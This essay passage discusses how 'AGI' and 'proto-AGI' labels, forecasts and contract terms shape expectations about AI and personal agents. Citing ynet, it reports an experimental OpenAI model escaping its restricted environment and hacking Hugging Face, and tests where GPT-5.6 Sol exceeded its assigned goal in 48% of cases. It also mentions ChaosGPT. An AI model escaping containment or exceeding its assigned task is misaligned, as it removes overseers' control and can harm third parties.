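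In the first experiment by Langer and colleagues, "artificial intelligence" scored 0.63 points higher for humanlikeness than "computer program" when participants had no other information. This offers some support for the idea that a name can direct attention to a system's supposed inner life. If "proto-AGI" has a similar effect, Muse's owners might wonder whether it resents them and think less about whether it will send their address to a stranger. A misplaced worry can still lead to a sensible precaution, since someone who suspects that Muse is conscious and scheming probably won't give it access to their bank account.

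### When a warning is useful

People who use strong language about AGI sometimes intend it as a warning, as Demis Hassabis said of his own remarks in May. His explanation doesn't show whether anyone prepared in response.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives a reason to think such warnings are needed. He compared forecasts from early 2025 with the following 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they expected within six months happened in six to 18. He says he also expected too little, even though critics had accused him of believing the companies' hype. On this evidence, someone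 who ignored all the companies' predictions would have been less prepared than someone who believed them and added a year.

But a warning also has to tell people what to prepare for. On the day it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gave it two labels, Greg Brockman's "AGI era" and "Critical", the highest level on the company's scale for cyberattack abilities. ynet's *OpenAI חשפה את GPT-6 וטוענת* explains that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them, even in well-defended systems, without an expert guiding each step. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and launch to add safeguards.

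An incident during that period had shown why safeguards were necessary. According to ynet, an experimental OpenAI model, which the company said was not Astra, got out of its restricted environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then wrote new tests of how models behave when a task is very hard or impossible. In these tests, without the safeguards used in real products, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its assigned goal in 48% of cases and Astra in none.

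Because "Critical" refers to a particular ability, engineers knew what to defend against, which they could not have learned from "the AGI era." That phrase may still have helped get people's attention, but "proto-AGI" can serve as a warning about personal agents only if someone adds what the agents can now do and who should act on it.

### AutoGPT and the cost of premature claims

Personal agents have already been through one cycle of excitement. On 30 March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, Toran Bruce Richards published AutoGPT, a program that ran the model in a loop like OpenClaw's to pursue goals the user set. It collected over 100,000 stars on GitHub within about a month. Yohei Nakajima, an investor, released a similar program little more than a hundred lines long. He called it BabyAGI, a name that, like "proto-AGI", suggests an early form of AGI.

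Neither program was much use for real work. AutoGPT often repeated steps without making progress, including searches it had already done, and ran up a bill for using the model. This isn't surprising in hindsight, since METR later put GPT-4's time horizon at about four minutes, and running the model in a loop can't make up for that.

Some of the people who were disappointed wrongly concluded in 2023 that agents were a fad, when the problem was that GPT-4 was too weak for the job. Less than three years later, OpenClaw was doing far more with the same basic design, mainly because the models had improved.

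Within weeks of AutoGPT's release, someone set up a version called ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity. It looked up nuclear weapons and posted threats on Twitter, but nothing came of it. The episode showed that someone would try this as soon as the software existed, regardless of how capable the model was.

A little arithmetic shows how premature claims can do harm. Let p be the probability that a listener gives to AGI having arrived before hearing any announcement. Let h be the chance that a company announces AGI if it has arrived, and f the chance that a company announces it anyway if it hasn't. After an announcement, the listener should believe that AGI has arrived with probability

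hp / (hp + f(1 − p))

Suppose p is 10% and h is 90%. If companies rarely make false announcements, so that f is 5%, an announcement should raise the listener's estimate from 10% to 67%. If f is 50%, the estimate should rise only to 17%. Frequent false announcements therefore give listeners good reason to doubt even the one that will eventually be true.

Some claims have been premature. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of its 11 forecasts by early September, and four of those had missed. The misses included predictions that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. The site deliberately picks the loudest predictions, so this is not a fair sample. It also counts a forecast that comes true a year late as a miss. Its results can still be consistent with Todd's, because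 a prediction for 2025 can miss its deadline and be closer to the truth than a cautious one for 2035.

The argument about false alarms is sound, but it is less clear that the public has stopped listening. Gallup (2026) found that Americans, especially young adults, had cooled toward AI after two years of improving attitudes. Young adults had become more skeptical of AI's overall impact, of how businesses use it and of its effect on jobs, but someone can hold those views because they think AI works too well. In Quinnipiac's poll, a slight majority found progress faster than expected, which also doesn't suggest a public that has heard too many empty promises. These polls mostly show that people dislike AI, rather than that they doubt its abilities.

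### A contract that depended on AGI

For several years, a declaration of AGI would have had legal consequences for OpenAI and Microsoft. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the wording back to 2019, when OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end if OpenAI achieved AGI. "Pre-AGI" covered everything short of AGI, so calling a system an early or partial AGI would not have affected those rights, and the important question was who could declare that OpenAI had achieved AGI.

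OpenAI's charter defined AGI too vaguely to settle whether a given system qualified, and the $100 billion profit test that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly adopted in 2023 measured profit rather than ability. A personal agent could in principle pass that test by being popular, even if it could never do most human work. If 400 million people paid $20 a month for one, it would take in $96 billion a year, and after costs its total profit might reach $100 billion within several years.

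In October 2025, the companies changed the procedure. If OpenAI declared AGI, a panel of independent experts would have to verify it. Microsoft (2025) set out what depended on AGI under the new terms:

- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and the exclusive right of its Azure cloud service to offer OpenAI's models to programmers, lasted until AGI.
- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
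- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.

Some of Microsoft's rights no longer depended on whether something was called AGI. Microsoft could use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any that came after AGI, and it could now pursue AGI by itself. But a lot of money was still at stake. OpenAI stood to gain from an early verdict that AGI had arrived, and Microsoft, which also owned about 27% of OpenAI, had reasons to prefer a late one. The panel made sense because neither company could be trusted to judge. Its members would still have needed a definition, and in February 2026 the companies said only that the one in their contract hadn't changed.

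They never had to use it. On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement under which Microsoft's license continues until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue until 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes that phrase to mean that the AGI clause is gone, and The Decoder also reports this. The terms now depend on dates and a payment cap instead of an event that nobody could define.

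Four months later, Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era. When one asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he said the term no longer had a contractual trigger attached and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted in Siegler). Under the October terms, a formal declaration would have gone to the panel. With that clause gone, he could say "we're there" without setting off a contractual process with Microsoft. This doesn't show that he spoke up because the clause had gone, since Astra was also a much stronger model than anything OpenAI had released before.

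### Forecasts with and without conditions

Hassabis now expects AGI in 2028 or 2029. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that in December 2025 he thought it could be five to 10 years away, and that by May 2026 he was suggesting around 2030 or possibly sooner. Brockman thinks AGI is already here, and Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* quotes his prediction that people looking back in a couple of years will date its creation to "about this time".

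Hassabis and Brockman could agree about everything Astra can do, even though their difference of two or three years looks like a disagreement about how fast AI is improving. In April, Hassabis listed what was still missing, including continual learning, better memory and more consistent reasoning. Brockman doesn't mind where a system stores what it learns, so a Dot that keeps good notes might satisfy him but not Hassabis.

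A change in one person's forecast is therefore more informative than a gap between two people's, as long as that person hasn't changed the definition. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, both think AGI is closer than they used to, though they may define it differently. Hassabis's estimate has moved several years closer within a year. Inc. Russia reports that Legg has raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, after a run of scientific results in late November that included a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

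Some forecasts of AGI don't define it. The *State of AI Report 2026*, from the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its list of nine predictions for the coming year with only "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone will grade this. The report grades its own predictions, which is rare. It counted two of last year's ten as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong. It also requires a prediction with several conditions to meet all of them. "AGI 2027" has no conditions, so in a year Benaich could defend calling it either correct or wrong.

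Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, deals with this by replacing the word with a list. Its main question on AGI asks when the first general AI system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced". *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on the prediction market Manifold, repeats the conditions. A single system has to do all of the following:

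- **Conversation:** pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges ask difficult questions and can send text, images and audio.
- **Physical work:** assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, when connected to suitable robotic equipment.
- **Knowledge:** answer questions from many academic fields with high accuracy overall and no very weak field.
- **Programming:** solve nearly all of a set of coding problems of the kind used in job interviews.

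The Metaculus question requires a single system, so forecasters can't add together what several different AIs can do. In the second half of 2026, its median forecast was 8 November 2030, and the middle half of the forecasts ran from March 2028 to October 2036. Metaculus also has a question about "weakly general" AI, with easier tests and no robot, for which the median was 3 September 2027. On the same website in the same months, the choice of conditions moved the date by about three years, roughly as much as the gap between Hassabis and Brockman.

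The copy on Manifold has identical conditions but an expected date of early 2036. Its traders may be more skeptical, but an expected date is also an average, which a few very late guesses can push later. If five people guess 2028, 2029, 2030, 2040 and 2060, the middle guess is 2030 and the average is 2037.

The Metaculus test has clear conditions, but they can still be the wrong ones. Nadia's agent has no hands to build a toy car, so it fails the test however well it runs her life. A system that passed all four parts could still book a hotel using last month's budget. Someone also has to run the tests, and no company has much reason to teach its best model to build a toy car. Metaculus may therefore settle the question well after a system could have passed.

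Lee describes a definition closer to paid work, used by the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of AI experts and superforecasters. A system counts as AGI if it beats experts in the top tenth at 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost. The panel's median forecast for such a system was 2050.

| Forecaster | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Brockman | No stated test | About September 2026 |
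| *State of AI Report* | Not stated | 2027 |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Several easier tests, without a robot | September 2027 |
| Hassabis | Continual learning, better memory, consistent reasoning | 2028 or 2029 |
| Metaculus, general AI | The four tests above | November 2030 |
| LEAP | Beat top experts at 90% of non-physical tasks at limited cost | 2050 |

Different definitions can't explain all of the 20-year gap between the Metaculus and LEAP forecasts. LEAP's definition is stricter about cost and expertise, but it leaves out physical work, which should make it easier to meet. The LEAP panel also answered in April and May 2026, before Astra, and Todd found that superforecasters had underestimated recent progress more than anyone. Asking the same people about both definitions on the same day would separate the effect of the definitions from the effect of who answered and when.

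Many professional AI forecasters have largely stopped using the term "AGI." Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that careful forecasters now say which milestone they mean, such as an AI that can fully automate AI research or one that can do every digital task. He gives the first a little less than a 50% chance of arriving in 2027, an estimate readers can dispute without first agreeing on what "AGI" means.

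A forecaster could do the same for personal agents by asking whether, by the end of 2027, any agent will work for 100 volunteers for 90 days and correctly complete 95% of the errands that examiners chose in advance. Some errands would depend on a fact the volunteer had changed at least two weeks earlier. People could estimate the probability of this without first agreeing on whether such an agent would be a proto-AGI.
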